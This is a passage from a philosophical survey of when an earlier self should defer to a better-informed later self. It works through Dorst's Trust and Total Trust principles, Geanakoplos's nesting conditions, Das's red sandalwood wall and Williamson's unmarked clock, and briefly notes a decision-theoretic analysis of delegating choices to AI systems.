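In the ozone example, both sides are 0 when q is a and ρ is the later self's probabilities in b, so the conflict disappears. The principle seems right, but it guarantees very little. Any later self who conditionalizes on factive evidence satisfies it, provided every state has positive probability. If she would have the same probabilities in v as in w, her evidence is the same in both, and by factivity that evidence is true in v. The supposition P = P_w therefore implies her evidence in w, so conditionalizing on that evidence first makes no difference. New Reflection thus holds even in Geanakoplos's non-nested example, where the earlier self expects to lose 1/7 by deferring.

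Dorst and colleagues give a more extreme example. Two states, a and b, are equally likely, and in each the expert gives the true state a probability of only 0.2. Learning the expert's probabilities would reveal the state to both the earlier self and the expert, so New Reflection holds. Suppose the expert chooses between a $1 bet on a and a $1 bet on b. In either state, the expert gives the other state a probability of 0.8 and bets on it. The expert is therefore certain to lose a dollar, although the earlier self could have picked either bet and expected to break even.

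Nobody could become this anti-expert by conditionalizing. The anti-expert rules out neither state, so conditionalizing would produce the same probabilities in both. But a later self might resemble it if she misjudged what her evidence supports, and a theory of deference should explain why one shouldn't defer to her. Dorst considers the objection that evidence could also be an anti-guide. God might announce that the credence your evidence supports in q is high exactly when q is false. Dorst replies that the announcement describes your evidence as it was before you heard it. Once you have taken the announcement into account, the credence your evidence now supports need not be misleading.

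Another popular principle requires one's credence in a proposition to equal the credence one expects the expert to have. The anti-expert passes this test, since the average of 0.2 and 0.8 is ½. The ozone scientists fail it, because the earlier self's credence in a, that the ozone layer is decaying, is ½, but she expects her later credence to average ¾. She can foresee this increase and still have no reason to keep the decision from her later self.

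### Keeping only the lower bound

Dorst's alternative begins with *Simple Trust*, which replaces the exact value in Reflection with a lower bound:

π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t.

The supposition that the later self's credence in q is at least t may also contain information that she lacks. But it can't count against q if her credence tracks the truth. If it did, q would be less likely where her credence is at least t than where it is below t, and her credence would not track the truth. A later self who learned that her credence was at least t would therefore have no reason to lower it. The earlier self should respond to this information as the later self would, so on that supposition she should also have a credence of at least t in q. The supposition that the later self's credence is exactly t can count against q, because it also rules out every higher credence.

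The ozone example satisfies Simple Trust. The later self's credence in a is at least ½ in both states, so supposing that it reaches a threshold of ½ or less leaves the earlier self's credence in a at ½, which meets the threshold. If the later self's credence in a is above ½, the state is a. Her credence in b is above 0 only in b, so b is certain on the supposition that this credence reaches any positive threshold.

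Simple Trust also gives an upper bound when applied to the negation of q. On the supposition that your later self's credence in q is at most t, your own should be at most t. The two bounds together don't entail Reflection. In the ozone example, the earlier self's credence in a is ½ on the supposition that her later credence in a is at least ½, and 0 on the supposition that it is at most ½. It is also 0 on the supposition that her later credence is exactly ½, where Reflection requires ½.

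Simple Trust fails in each of the earlier examples where deferring loses money. In the example without nesting, the later self's credence in b is at least 3/5 in every state, while the earlier self's is only 3/7. In the example without positive introspection, the later self's credence in c reaches ½ only in b, where c is false. If the person looking at the white wall receives false evidence, she is sure to become certain that it is red, though her credence beforehand is 0.99.

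The principle also limits how far the earlier self's opinion about q can depart from her opinion about what she will think of q. If she is at least s confident that her later credence in q will be at least t, her own credence in q must be at least s × t. For example, if she is 0.9 confident that her later credence in q will be at least 0.9, her current credence in q must be at least 0.81. If her current credence in q is 0.1, she can assign a probability of at most 1/9 to later having a credence of 0.9 or above.

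*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves a similar lower bound, in a theorem called Self-Trust, for a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics and revises its probabilities for logical sentences over time. Roughly, the reasoner's present probability for a sentence, given that its probability for that sentence will be above p at a specified later time, is at least about p. In the theorem, this condition takes effect gradually around p. The paper describes the version with a sharp threshold as false and undesirable.

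### From propositions to quantities

Simple Trust covers unconditional credences only. Dorst extends it to conditional ones and calls the result *Trust*:

π(q | p and P(q | p) ≥ t) ≥ t.

The idea is that whatever one learns, the expert's response to it should remain a guide. Dorst proved that Value implies Trust, and that the two are equivalent for a later self who conditionalizes. For such a self, Trust requires positive introspection, plus factivity and nesting among the states that some body of evidence leaves open, which is almost exactly what Geanakoplos's theorem requires. Dorst had arrived at Trust independently before he found the theorem, and he counts the match in Trust's favour. He conjectured that Trust and Value are equivalent for all experts.

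The conjecture is false. Husic and Fitelson, two of his co-authors on the 2021 paper, used computational methods to find a counterexample with three states and a bet that the later self can accept or decline.

| State | Earlier self's probability | Later self's probabilities for states 1, 2 and 3 | Payoff of the bet | Later self's estimate of the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 29 | 6.9 |
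| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −13 | 0.6 |

The later self accepts the bet in every state. The earlier self satisfies Trust, but by her probabilities the bet's expected payoff is −0.26, so she would rather decline.

A diagram shows what Trust leaves out. With three states, every set of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty in one state. The later self's three possible sets of probabilities are the corners of a smaller triangle inside it, and the earlier self's point lies just outside this smaller triangle. A threshold for the probability of a proposition corresponds to a line parallel to one side of the large triangle, and a threshold for a conditional probability corresponds to a line through one of its corners. No line of either kind separates the earlier self's point from all three of the later self's points.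 The bet has three different payoffs, none of them 0, so its break-even points form a line that is neither parallel to a side nor through a corner, and this line does separate them.

*Total Trust* covers lines at every angle by applying to any quantity that varies from state to state, such as the payoff of a bet or the number of inches of rain. Write Est(X) for the later self's estimate of a quantity X, which is the average of its possible values weighted by her probabilities, and Est_π(X) for the earlier self's. Total Trust then requires, for every X and t:

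Est_π(X | Est(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Simple Trust is the special case of Total Trust in which X is 1 if q is true and 0 if it is false. In the counterexample, the later self's estimate of the bet is at least 0.3 in every state, but the earlier self's is −0.26, so Total Trust fails.

Total Trust still allows modest experts, including some who are modest in every state. Suppose that a and b are equally likely, and that the later self's credence in a is 0.9 if a is true and 0.2 if b is true. She is never certain what her own probabilities are, and the earlier self can't reflect her. Consider a bet that gains x in a and loses y in b. If y is less than x/4, the later self accepts the bet in both states, and if y is more than 9x, she declines it in both. The earlier self would do the same in each case. In between, the later self accepts only in a, where the bet wins. Deferring to her never lowers the expected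 payoff and often raises it. Geanakoplos's theorems don't cover her, because she rules out neither state and so can't have reached her probabilities by conditionalizing.

Dorst and colleagues prove that with finitely many states, Total Trust and Value are equivalent. The table shows which principles hold in each example.

| Example | Reflection | New Reflection | Simple Trust | Trust | Total Trust and Value |
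|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip on Red Rum | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ozone | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Credence 0.9 or 0.8 in the truth | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Three-state counterexample | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Evidence not nested | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Anti-expert | no | yes | no | no | no |

### Why Total Trust and Value are equivalent

Value implies Total Trust. Suppose Total Trust fails for some quantity X and threshold t, so that the earlier self's estimate of X, conditional on the later self's estimate being at least t, is some number c below t. Suppose also that the later self can choose between X and a sure payment s, where s is below t but higher than both c and any estimate below t that she might have. She then takes X if her estimate is at least t, and the payment otherwise. The earlier self therefore values deferring at an average of c and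 s, or at just c if the later self is sure to take X. Both are less than s, so the earlier self expects to do better by taking the payment now, and Value fails.

For the other direction, suppose that Value fails. As before, let L be the payoff of the later self's choice. Then, for some option O, the earlier self's estimate of O − L is positive. If Total Trust holds, the later self's estimate of O − L must be positive in at least one state that the earlier self gives positive probability. Otherwise the earlier self would be certain that the later self's estimate was 0 or less, and by the upper-bound version of Total Trust her own estimate would be 0 or less too.

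The later self could expect to do better with O than with her own choice. This is possible because a modest self doesn't know which state she is in, so she doesn't know what she will choose.

Let α be the highest estimate she has of A − L for any option A in any state with positive probability, and let A now be an option that reaches it. Wherever her estimate of A − L is α, A must be her favourite option, since an option she liked better would have given a higher estimate. If there are no ties, she picks A in all of those states, so A − L is 0 there. Given that her estimate of A − L is at least α, the earlier self's estimate of it is therefore 0. Since α is positive, this violates Total Trust. Dorst and colleagues deal with ties by adjusting the payoffs slightly, so that every set of probabilities has a single best option.

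Dorst and colleagues also show that Value fails exactly when a bookmaker can guarantee a sure loss by offering one bet to the earlier self and another to the later self. In the example without nesting, the later self always accepts a bet that pays −1, 1 and −1 in the three states. Before any evidence arrives, a bookmaker could offer the earlier self the opposite side of that bet for a small fee. She would accept, because its expected payoff is 1/7 before the fee. Later she would also accept the original bet from him. The two bets cancel out, so she loses the fee in every state. This result covers only fixed options, since a bookmaker who lets the later self's credence set the price can profit even in the ozone example.

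### Deference and expected accuracy

People often defer to someone because they expect her opinions to be more accurate than their own. Whether this expectation is equivalent to Value depends on how one measures accuracy. Most philosophers working on the subject require a measure to be *strictly proper*, which means that the expected score of any set of probabilities, calculated using that set, is better than that of any fixed alternative.

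One direction is simple, because choosing which probabilities to have, for a reward that depends on their accuracy, is a decision. If the accuracy measure is strictly proper, the later self would choose her own probabilities. So if Value holds, the earlier self expects the later self's probabilities to be at least as accurate as her current ones.

The reverse does not hold on the usual measures, which score only credences in propositions. Levinstein showed in 2019 that expecting the expert to be at least as accurate on all these measures is equivalent to Simple Trust. So in the three-state counterexample, the earlier self expects the later self to be more accurate on every standard measure, but still expects to lose money by letting her bet.

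Dorst and colleagues therefore also score estimates of quantities. One strictly proper measure gives most weight to whether an estimate of the bet's payoff falls on the right side of 0. On this measure, the earlier self expects the later self to be less accurate than herself, with an expected inaccuracy of 1.107 compared with 1.082. The earlier self totally trusts the later self about a quantity exactly when she expects the later self's estimate of it to be at least as accurate as her own on every strictly proper measure.

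This result depends on admitting a wide range of accuracy measures. Some philosophers hold that only the Brier score, which squares the distance between a credence and the truth, is reasonable. Suppose the earlier self gives three states probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. In the first two states the later self's probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and in the third they match the earlier self's. The earlier self expects the later self to have the better Brier score on every proposition. But conditional on the later self being 0.9 confident of the first state, the earlier self's probability for that state is only 0.8, so even Simple Trust fails. In the first two states, the later self would accept a bet that gains 15 cents in the first state and loses 85 cents otherwise. The earlier self therefore expects to lose 2.5 cents by deferring on this bet.

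Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, proves the equivalence more directly, using a family of measures that Jason Konek defined in terms of bets. On these measures, a set of probabilities is inaccurate in a state to the extent that it favours bets that lose in that state or rejects bets that win, weighted by the size of the loss or missed gain. Because the measures count bad decisions, the link between accuracy and good decisions is less surprising. Molinari also shows that if Total Trust fails for one bet, it fails for a range of bets with similar payoffs, so an earlier self who has found one such bet can't dismiss it as an isolated case.

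### Which later selves deserve deference

Total Trust covers infinitely many quantities, so nobody can check it case by case. Dorst and colleagues also describe directly what the later self's probabilities must look like. The *candidates* are the sets of probabilities the later self might have. A candidate's *informed* version is the result of updating it on the fact that it is the later self's actual set of probabilities. A candidate is *modestly informed* if it is an average, with any weights, of its own informed version and the other candidates it leaves open. Dorst and colleagues prove that the earlier self totally trusts the later self exactly when the earlier self's probabilities are an average of the candidates and every candidate she leaves open is modestly informed.

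In the ozone example, when b is true, the later self gives each state probability ½. The informed version of this candidate is certain of b, and the only other candidate is certain of a. Averaging these two equally gives ½ for each state, so the candidate is modestly informed. The earlier self has the same probabilities, so she passes too. The anti-expert fails because its candidates are not modestly informed. When a is true, its credence in a is 0.2, but its informed version has credence 1 and the other candidate has 0.8, and no average of 1 and 0.8 is as low as 0.2. In the example without nesting, the candidates are all modestly informed, but the earlier self isn't an average of them, because her credence in b is 3/7 and none of theirs is below 3/5.

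The theorem also helps explain why Reflection rules out modesty. If every candidate satisfies Reflection, each modest one must be an average of the other candidates it leaves open. A candidate more extreme than all the rest can't be an average of them, so it must be certain of its own probabilities. Every other candidate is then an average of candidates that are certain of their own probabilities, and so gives no probability to any modest candidate being the right one. Dorst and colleagues include a candidate's own informed version in the average, which allows the candidate to give the others some probability without being an average of them.

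Small differences in the later self's probabilities can determine whether an earlier self should defer to her. In another of their examples, her probabilities for three states, in sixteenths, are 8, 4 and 4 in state 1, 5, 8 and 3 in state 2, and 4, 4 and 8 in state 3. An earlier self who thinks the states equally likely can let her make any decision. But if her probabilities in state 2 are 6, 8 and 2 instead, no earlier self can. A bet that pays 5, −1 and −10 in the three states shows why. She always declines it with the original probabilities, but after the change she accepts it only in state 2, where she loses 1.

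Nobody knows a future self's probabilities to the nearest sixteenth, so the theorem is of little use as a practical test. It is more useful for judging theories of evidence. Value implies, for example, that the later self's certainties satisfy positive introspection, even if she didn't reach them by conditionalizing. Anyone who thinks that rational people should defer to their better-informed selves on every decision must explain why rational certainty has this feature, and Dorst and colleagues leave that question open. The certainties of Williamson's agent with imprecise eyesight don't satisfy positive introspection.

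### Deferring on some questions only

Most people don't want to defer to an expert on every decision. They consult a weather forecaster only about the weather. Dorst and colleagues represent a question by dividing the states into cells, one for each answer. The earlier self can defer on that question alone if Value holds for every choice whose payoffs depend only on the answer.

A later self with poor introspection may be trustworthy in this limited way. In Geanakoplos's example without positive introspection, the later self rules out a when the state is b, and rules out nothing when it is a or c. The earlier self expects to lose 2/3 by letting her handle a bet whose payoff differs between b and c. But the earlier self can safely defer to her on whether the state is a. In a and c, the later self has the same probabilities as the earlier self, so she bets the same way. In b, she knows that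 the state isn't a, so she gets every bet on that question right.

On a single question, one of Value and Reflection can hold without the other, even if the expert knows her own probabilities perfectly. The forum series *Deference and Delegation* presents the 2021 paper informally, and one of its posts, *Local Trust*, gives the example of a forecaster called Alice.

| Alice's credence in rain | How often she has it | Chance of rain when she does |
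|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing her forecast, you give rain a probability of 40%. If you learn that her credence is at least 75%, yours becomes exactly 75%. For every other threshold, learning that her credence is at least that high also makes yours at least that high, so you totally trust her about rain. But if you learn that her credence is exactly 75%, yours becomes 70%, so you don't reflect her.

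So Alice can be the better judge even if you can sometimes improve on her decisions. Suppose a bet gains $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't. If you decide before hearing her forecast, you should decline and get nothing. If you let Alice decide, she accepts when her forecast of rain is 75% or 100%, and you expect to gain $1.20. If you can hear her forecast and then decide for yourself, you accept only at 100%, and your expected gain rises to about $1.87. Total Trust supports letting her decide if you would otherwise decide without her forecast, but not if you can hear it first.

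Dorst and colleagues proved that Value on a question implies Total Trust on that question, and conjectured the converse. The proof of the converse for all decisions doesn't carry over directly, because it applies Total Trust to the difference between an option's payoff and the payoff of the later self's choice. This difference depends on what she chooses as well as on the answer to the question.

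The forum series mentions delegation and oversight as applications, and Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, analyze delegation to AI systems. If a system shares a person's values, she should be willing to delegate every decision to it only if she totally trusts it. If its values may differ from hers, and it is certain of its own beliefs and values, she must also expect to agree with its preferences once she learns those beliefs and values. Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less. In one example, a person thinks rain is as likely as not, and a system with her values will give it a probability of either 0.6 or 0.4. She considers the system so underconfident that learning its probability was 0.6 would make her certain of rain, and learning it was 0.4 would make her certain of no rain. She should let it handle any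 bet on rain, even though it would decline a bet she would want to accept if she knew its probability was 0.6. That bet gains 10 cents if it rains and loses 90 cents if it doesn't.

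## The case that a better-informed self can be unsafe, and the reply

An earlier self can safely defer on every decision to a later self whose evidence is factive, positively introspective and nested. Several of the agents who didn't meet these conditions and lost money, such as the buyer in the sales trick, had also been careless with their information. If only carelessness could make evidence non-nested, nobody would have reason to distrust a later self who made no mistakes.

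Das argues that people sometimes have grounds for not leaving a choice to a better-informed future self. In his main case, the later self uses two ordinary senses, believes exactly what her evidence supports, and knows at least as much as before in every state. Even so, her earlier self should have made the choice instead of leaving it to her.

### The red sandalwood wall

Someone is about to enter a room, where she will look at a wall and smell it. She is 0.99 confident that the wall is red and made of sandalwood. She gives a probability of 0.005 to its being sandalwood but white, under a lamp that makes it look red. She gives another 0.005 to its being red but made of ordinary wood, smeared with sandalwood perfume. She has conclusive evidence that it isn't both white and ordinary. (Perhaps she knows that any hoaxer could afford the lamp or the perfume, but not both.)

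If the wall is red, she will see that it is, and if it is sandalwood, she will smell that it is. Suppose that evidence is always true. The lamp then prevents her from learning the colour of a white wall, but it doesn't affect her sense of smell, so she still learns that the wall is sandalwood. Because the white wall looks just as a red one would, she can't tell that she has learned nothing by looking. The perfume has the same effect on her sense of smell and doesn't affect her sight.

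| State | Earlier probability | States her later evidence leaves open | Later credence that the wall is red sandalwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS: red, sandalwood | 0.99 | RS | 1 |
| RO: red, ordinary wood | 0.005 | RS, RO | about 0.995 |
| WS: white, sandalwood | 0.005 | RS, WS | about 0.995 |

This case has the same structure as Geanakoplos's example without nesting. The evidence in RO and the evidence in WS overlap at RS, but neither contains the other. Factivity and positive introspection both hold.

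Her confidence that the wall is red sandalwood rises whatever happens. In RO she has ruled out WS, one of the two states in which the wall isn't red sandalwood, but no state in which it is. In WS she has likewise ruled out RO, using the other sense.

Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and nothing otherwise, and a sure payment of 0.9925. Before she enters, the bet is worth 0.99 to her, so she should take the payment. Afterwards, it is worth at least 0.995 to her in every state, so she will take the bet. Her earlier self therefore expects to lose 0.0025 by leaving the choice to her later self.

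With this kind of bet, deferring loses money only when the sure payment is between 0.99 and about 0.995, and the loss is at most about half a cent for each dollar the bet could pay. Below that range, both selves take the bet. Above it, the later self takes the bet only in RS and the payment otherwise, which is better than taking the payment every time. A person who knew this could settle the choice in advance when the payment fell inside the range, and look first when it didn't.

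Requiring evidence to be true (factivity) is not enough to make deference safe. Someone who holds that perception gives us evidence about the outside world might conclude otherwise from Das's example of the white wall. There the agent only looked at the wall, and her confidence was bound to rise, and waiting was a mistake, only if her evidence could be false. With a second sense, she becomes certain of RS in every state if false evidence is possible, but she takes the same bet and expects to lose 0.0025 even if it isn't.

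### Guaranteed rises in credence

Das calls a way of updating *biased* in favour of a proposition if it raises the agent's credence in that proposition in every state. This is a stronger condition than raising it on average. In the ozone example, the agent's credence that the layer is decaying rises on average but stays the same in one state, so the updating isn't biased, and deferring is safe.

If credence in a proposition is guaranteed to rise, by contrast, there is always some choice for which deferring is a mistake. Let p be the earlier self's credence and c the lowest credence the later self might have. Suppose the choice is between a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true and a sure payment halfway between p and c. The earlier self prefers the payment and the later self prefers the bet in every state, so deferring lowers the expected payoff, by the earlier self's credence, by half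 of c − p. Das's figure of 0.9925 comes from this method, with p = 0.99 and c = 0.995.

Das then asks which evidence can produce a guaranteed rise when the earlier self gives every state some probability. He first considers evidence that satisfies both introspection principles and always leaves at least one state open, which can produce a guaranteed rise exactly when factivity fails. Suppose that in state w the evidence rules out w. If the evidence in another state v left w open, the two introspection principles would make the evidence in v and w the same, which is impossible because one leaves w open and the other rules it out. So no state's evidence leaves w open, and the agent is bound to become certain that w isn't actual. The white wall under false evidence is an example.

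For evidence that is factive and positively introspective, the answer depends on a property Das calls *divergence*. Evidence is divergent if, whenever the evidence in two states overlaps, some state's evidence leaves both states open. The wall case lacks this property. The evidence in RO and WS overlaps at RS, but no state's evidence leaves both RO and WS open, because at least one of her senses always works.

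Das proves that factive, positively introspective evidence can produce a guaranteed rise exactly when it isn't divergent. The proof that divergent evidence can't produce one starts from the largest possible bodies of evidence, those that no other body contains. If two of them overlapped, then by divergence some state's evidence would leave open both a state where she receives the first and a state where she receives the second. By positive introspection, that evidence would contain both bodies, and since no other body contains either of them, all three would be the same. The largest bodies therefore divide the states into cells. Her earlier credence in any proposition is an average of her credences conditional on each cell, so it can't be lower than all of them. In at least one state, then, her later credence is no higher than her earlier one.

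The argument for the other direction generalizes the wall example. If divergence fails, there are two states, like RO and WS, whose bodies of evidence are as large as possible and overlap, although no body of evidence includes both states. Suppose the two states have the same small probability and the overlap has more than half of the total. Any evidence the agent gets rules out at least one of the two states, so it removes at least half the probability of the proposition that one of them is actual. If the evidence leaves one of the states open, it also leaves the overlap open, so it removes less than half of the total probability and her credence in the proposition falls. If it rules out both states, her credence falls to zero. In both cases, her credence in the proposition's negation is bound to rise.

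All factive, nested evidence is divergent, because when two bodies of evidence overlap, the larger one includes both states. The converse fails, so some evidence that isn't nested still can't produce a guaranteed rise. Das presents his results as an improvement on Geanakoplos's proof that nesting is necessary, because they don't give any state a probability of zero. Rescaling the stakes also avoids zero probabilities, but Das's results add something about an agent who always knows what she is choosing. In the wall case she takes the bet in all three states, so she learns nothing about which state she is in from watching herself take it.

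### When both senses can fail at once

The wall case assumed that the wall couldn't be both white and ordinary. Suppose she can't rule this out, and call this fourth state WO. In WO both senses mislead her, so her evidence leaves all four states open. The evidence still isn't nested, but it is now divergent, because her evidence in WO leaves both RO and WS open. A guaranteed rise is therefore impossible.

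Das argues that deferring is then safe for any agent who always knows what she is choosing. In WO she can't rule out any of the four states, so she can know what she is choosing there only if she would choose the same option in all of them. Her probabilities in WO are the same as her earlier self's, so we can take this to be the option the earlier self would have picked. Deferring can't leave her worse off, since it leads to the same choice.

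This argument applies only to the very few decisions where the later self would do the same thing in every state, and so gains nothing by having looked. Suppose the hoaxer's budget is no longer limited, and each sense independently has a 0.005 chance of being fooled. RS then has a probability of 0.990025, RO and WS have 0.004975 each, and WO has 0.000025. She faces the original choice, with a sure payment of 0.9925. She takes the bet in RS, RO and WS, and takes the payment only in WO. Deferring has an expected payoff of about 0.99005, so she loses about 0.00245, nearly as much as before.

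In WO she doesn't know what she is choosing, because for all she can tell she is in a state where she would take the bet. If she noticed herself reaching for the payment, she could infer that both her senses had been fooled. Das finds it plausible that people usually know what they are doing, but he allows that this may not always be true. If an agent can fail to know what she is doing without being irrational, his case requires only two senses that can fail separately, which most people have, and he can drop the odd stipulation that only one sense can fail.

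### The unmarked clock

In an example from Timothy Williamson, looking does more harm. A clock has an unmarked dial, and its minute hand points to one of sixty positions, all equally likely beforehand. Someone who looks can locate the hand to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, her evidence leaves open 52, 53 and 54.

As in the earlier example of three positions in a row, factivity holds but positive introspection fails. Her evidence would settle that the hand is between 52 and 54 only if the hand were at 53, so the probability, on that evidence, that it settles this is ⅓. Williamson constructs further models in which someone knows something even though, on her own evidence, it is extremely improbable that she knows it.

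She now considers whether the hand is at an odd or an even position. At 53, two of the three open positions are even, so she is ⅔ confident that it is even. At 54, two of the three are odd, so she is ⅔ confident that it is odd. The same happens at every position on the dial, so her evidence always favours the wrong answer. If she can bet a dollar at even odds on either answer, or decline, she will look, bet and lose a dollar every time. She can foresee this before looking, so she should refuse to let her choice depend on what she sees.

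She shouldn't refuse on every question. Suppose she can win a prize by naming a position no more than one step from the hand. She has a 1 in 20 chance if she guesses now, but is sure to win if she looks first.

Ahmed and Salow use only one case of evidence without a partition, the clock, against the rule that one should always look before deciding. They replace the rule with the advice to "make your act depend on the answer to a question", and they recommend looking if and only if it is a way to do this. Someone who could choose one act for an odd position and another for an even one would win every bet on the clock. Looking doesn't let her do that, because it makes her act depend on which three positions remain open, and she can't tell which three they are.

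Das agrees with Ahmed and Salow that the familiar rule contains some truth, but he thinks its defenders can dismiss the clock case too easily. The case works only if the person looking at the clock knows in advance how precise her eyesight is and if positive introspection can fail. Some philosophers, including Das, have rejected the first assumption. The wall case is harder to dismiss because positive introspection holds in it.

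### Reasoning from the value of evidence

The argument can also be reversed. If free evidence is always worth having, and only nested evidence is always worth having, then evidence must be nested, and Das's wall can't be as he describes it. Weatherson gives a deliberately crude version of this reasoning and credits more sophisticated ones to Jack Spencer and Dorst. He names Das and Williamson as its critics. Both sides can accept Geanakoplos's theorem, but they disagree about whether evidence has to be valuable for every choice.

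Dorst thinks it does, because evidence determines what a person ought to think. A theory of rationality should therefore explain why she ought to follow her evidence. No theory can explain that if she can know in advance that following her evidence will lead her to the worse option. He thinks this applies to her present evidence as well as her future evidence, because a modest person is uncertain what her present evidence supports.

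Dorst distinguishes this from being punished for rationality. Someone might threaten to empty your bank account if your opinions are rational. You would then know that being rational would cost you money, and every theory has to allow for that. But if all your options have the same payoffs whether or not you are rational, and being rational still makes you poorer, the loss comes only from your own choice. He sets aside the cost of getting evidence, the risk of misusing it, and any change it makes to what a person cares about. None of these plays a part in Das's wall case. If that case is possible, it is a counterexample to Value that Dorst can't dismiss as a hidden cost.

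His argument is very persuasive about the clock, which he names as one source of the evidence he objects to. The later self's credence in the true answer is always ⅓, so she would be more accurate, and richer, if she ignored what she saw and kept her credence at ½. It is hard to regard such evidence as a guide to whether the hand is at an odd position.

In the wall case, by contrast, her later opinion does track the truth. Her later credence that the wall is red sandalwood is 1 when it is and slightly lower when it isn't. On the Brier score, the earlier self even expects the later credence to be very slightly more accurate than her own, with a penalty of 0.0098998 against 0.0099. But the later credence is a little too high in the two bad states, and someone who sets the payment carefully can exploit this. It is much less obvious that rational evidence can never have this flaw. To rule it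 out, Dorst has to rely on Value in full generality. He argues that if Value fails for even one decision, one shouldn't always treat evidence as a guide. His critics can accept this and deny that one should always treat evidence as a guide.

### An argument from conditionals

Dorst also has an argument for nesting that doesn't mention decisions. His example is a pair of paintings, each of which may be real or fake. A viewer can tell that a real painting isn't a fake, but when she looks at a fake she should be unsure whether it is real. If the two paintings are independent, her evidence has the same structure as the wall case with four states. The argument works equally well for the wall, using two principles about indicative conditionals:

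- If someone should be certain of p on the supposition that q, she should be certain that if q, then p.
- If q is possible, she should not be certain both that if q, then p, and that if q, then not p.

In RO, the later self's evidence leaves open only RS and RO. On the supposition that the wall isn't red sandalwood, she is certain that it is red. By the first principle, she should be certain of the conditional "If the wall isn't red sandalwood, it is red." She is certain only of what is true in every state her evidence leaves open, and RS is one of those states, so the conditional is true in RS. But in RS her evidence leaves open only RS, so she is certain of the conditional there too.

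The same reasoning starting from WS shows that in RS she is also certain of "If the wall isn't red sandalwood, it is white." The second principle rules out certainty in both. Dorst proves more generally that, for factive, positively introspective evidence, one can define a conditional that obeys both principles if and only if the evidence is nested.

She can have definite views about these conditionals in RS even though she knows that the wall is red sandalwood. Dorst points out that people hold such views about conditionals whose "if" clause they know to be false. He is certain that Oswald shot Kennedy, and also certain that if Oswald didn't, someone else did. He doesn't believe that if Oswald didn't, nobody did. On his account, such views reflect how robust different certainties are. If he had to give up his certainty about Oswald, he would still be certain that somebody shot Kennedy. In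 RS, accepting the first conditional implies that her certainty about the colour is more robust than her certainty about the wood, and accepting the second implies the reverse.

Das replies that certainty in a conditional needn't involve any such ranking. Suppose she first sees that the wall is red. She is then certain that if it isn't sandalwood, it is still red. Next she smells that it is sandalwood, and trusts her nose as much as her eyes. She can go on believing the conditional. But if she supposes that only one of the two things she learned is true, she has no reason to be certain that the true one is the colour.

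This describes well what someone in RS should think. But the conditional in Das's example is weaker than the ones that produce the contradiction. "If it isn't sandalwood, it is red" is compatible with "If it isn't red, it is sandalwood", and someone in RS can be certain of both. His example therefore undermines the talk of robustness but doesn't show where the formal argument goes wrong.

A more direct reply is to deny that the conditional states a fact that holds or fails in each state no matter who is considering it. Many people would say that what "if" conveys depends on the speaker's information. In RO, she would use "If the wall isn't red sandalwood, it is red" to report what follows from her information there, namely the sight of a red wall. On this view, her certainty in RO doesn't make the sentence true as she would use it in RS. The argument then fails at its second step, and both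 principles survive. Dorst's proof concerns a conditional that picks out a fixed set of states, so anyone who uses the proof against Das needs to defend that view of conditionals.

### Making the wall case nested

Dorst accepts that two senses, or two paintings, can mislead someone separately, but he thinks Das's model of such cases has too few states. His version of the painting case splits the state in which both paintings are real into three. In one, the viewer is better placed to judge the first painting. In another, she is better placed to judge the second, and in the third, she is not better placed to judge either.

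In the wall case, it is enough to split RS into RS1, where she has a firmer grasp of the colour, and RS2, where she has a firmer grasp of the wood. In RO her evidence then leaves open only RO and RS1, and in WS it leaves open only WS and RS2, so the two bodies of evidence no longer overlap. If RS1 and RS2 each have a probability of 0.495, her credence that the wall is red sandalwood is still 0.99 in RO and WS, and she takes the sure payment there, but deferring is now profitable.

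One could also restore nesting by denying that the senses work separately. On this view, when the lamp defeats her eyes, her nose doesn't give her knowledge either, so her evidence in both RO and WS leaves open all three of the original states. The table shows each model's results when the choice is between the bet and a sure payment of 0.9925, which the earlier self would take.

| Model of the wall | Credence in red sandalwood when just one sense is fooled | Expected payoff of deferring | Gain or loss from deferring |
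|---|---|---|---|
| Das's model, with true evidence | about 0.995 | 0.99 | −0.0025 |
| The same, with false evidence allowed | 1 | 0.99 | −0.0025 |
| Fourth state added, senses independent | 0.995 | about 0.99005 | −0.00245 |
| Red sandalwood state split in two | 0.99 | 0.999925 | +0.007425 |
| If one sense fails, neither informs her | 0.99 | 0.999925 | +0.007425 |

Das finds both repairs implausible. He rejects the view that the senses fail together because people with one defective sense regularly learn about the world through the others. That is true, but such people usually know which sense is defective, and the person in RO doesn't. Someone could argue that an undetected hoax undermines everything she learns in the room, but that would be a demanding standard for evidence, because a trick on her sense of smell would deprive her of knowledge of a colour she sees perfectly well.

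Das argues against splitting RS by imagining that she has already been through a perfect simulation of the visit and knows exactly how the wall will look and smell. Suppose that RO is actual. When she enters, she sees that the wall is red, which rules out WS. She learns nothing new by smell. To rule out RS2 as well, she would need evidence distinguishing one kind of red sandalwood wall from another, and she can't get any by sight or smell.

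Dorst's work can be used to answer this. RS1 and RS2 differ in how her evidence supports what she knows, and needn't differ in anything she could see or smell. Dorst proves that factive, positively introspective evidence is nested exactly when one can treat each state as warranting a line of reasoning, a sequence of conclusions in a definite order. The evidence in a state leaves open exactly those states whose line of reasoning continues the one she has. In RO she has concluded only "red", so her evidence leaves open a state in which she would have gone on to conclude "sandalwood", but not one in which she would have concluded "sandalwood" first.

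The answer makes sense of the split, but it doesn't explain why one certainty must be firmer than the other. If she looks and sniffs at the same moment and trusts both senses equally, nothing in the story makes her certainty about the colour firmer than her certainty about the wood, or the reverse. Dorst's third state, in which neither certainty is firmer, covers this case. But then the person in RO must be able to rule that state out too. Otherwise, by symmetry, it would also be open in WS, and the overlap would return. So when her nose has been fooled without her noticing, she must somehow know that her two senses would not have been equally secure if both had worked.

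### Which premise to give up

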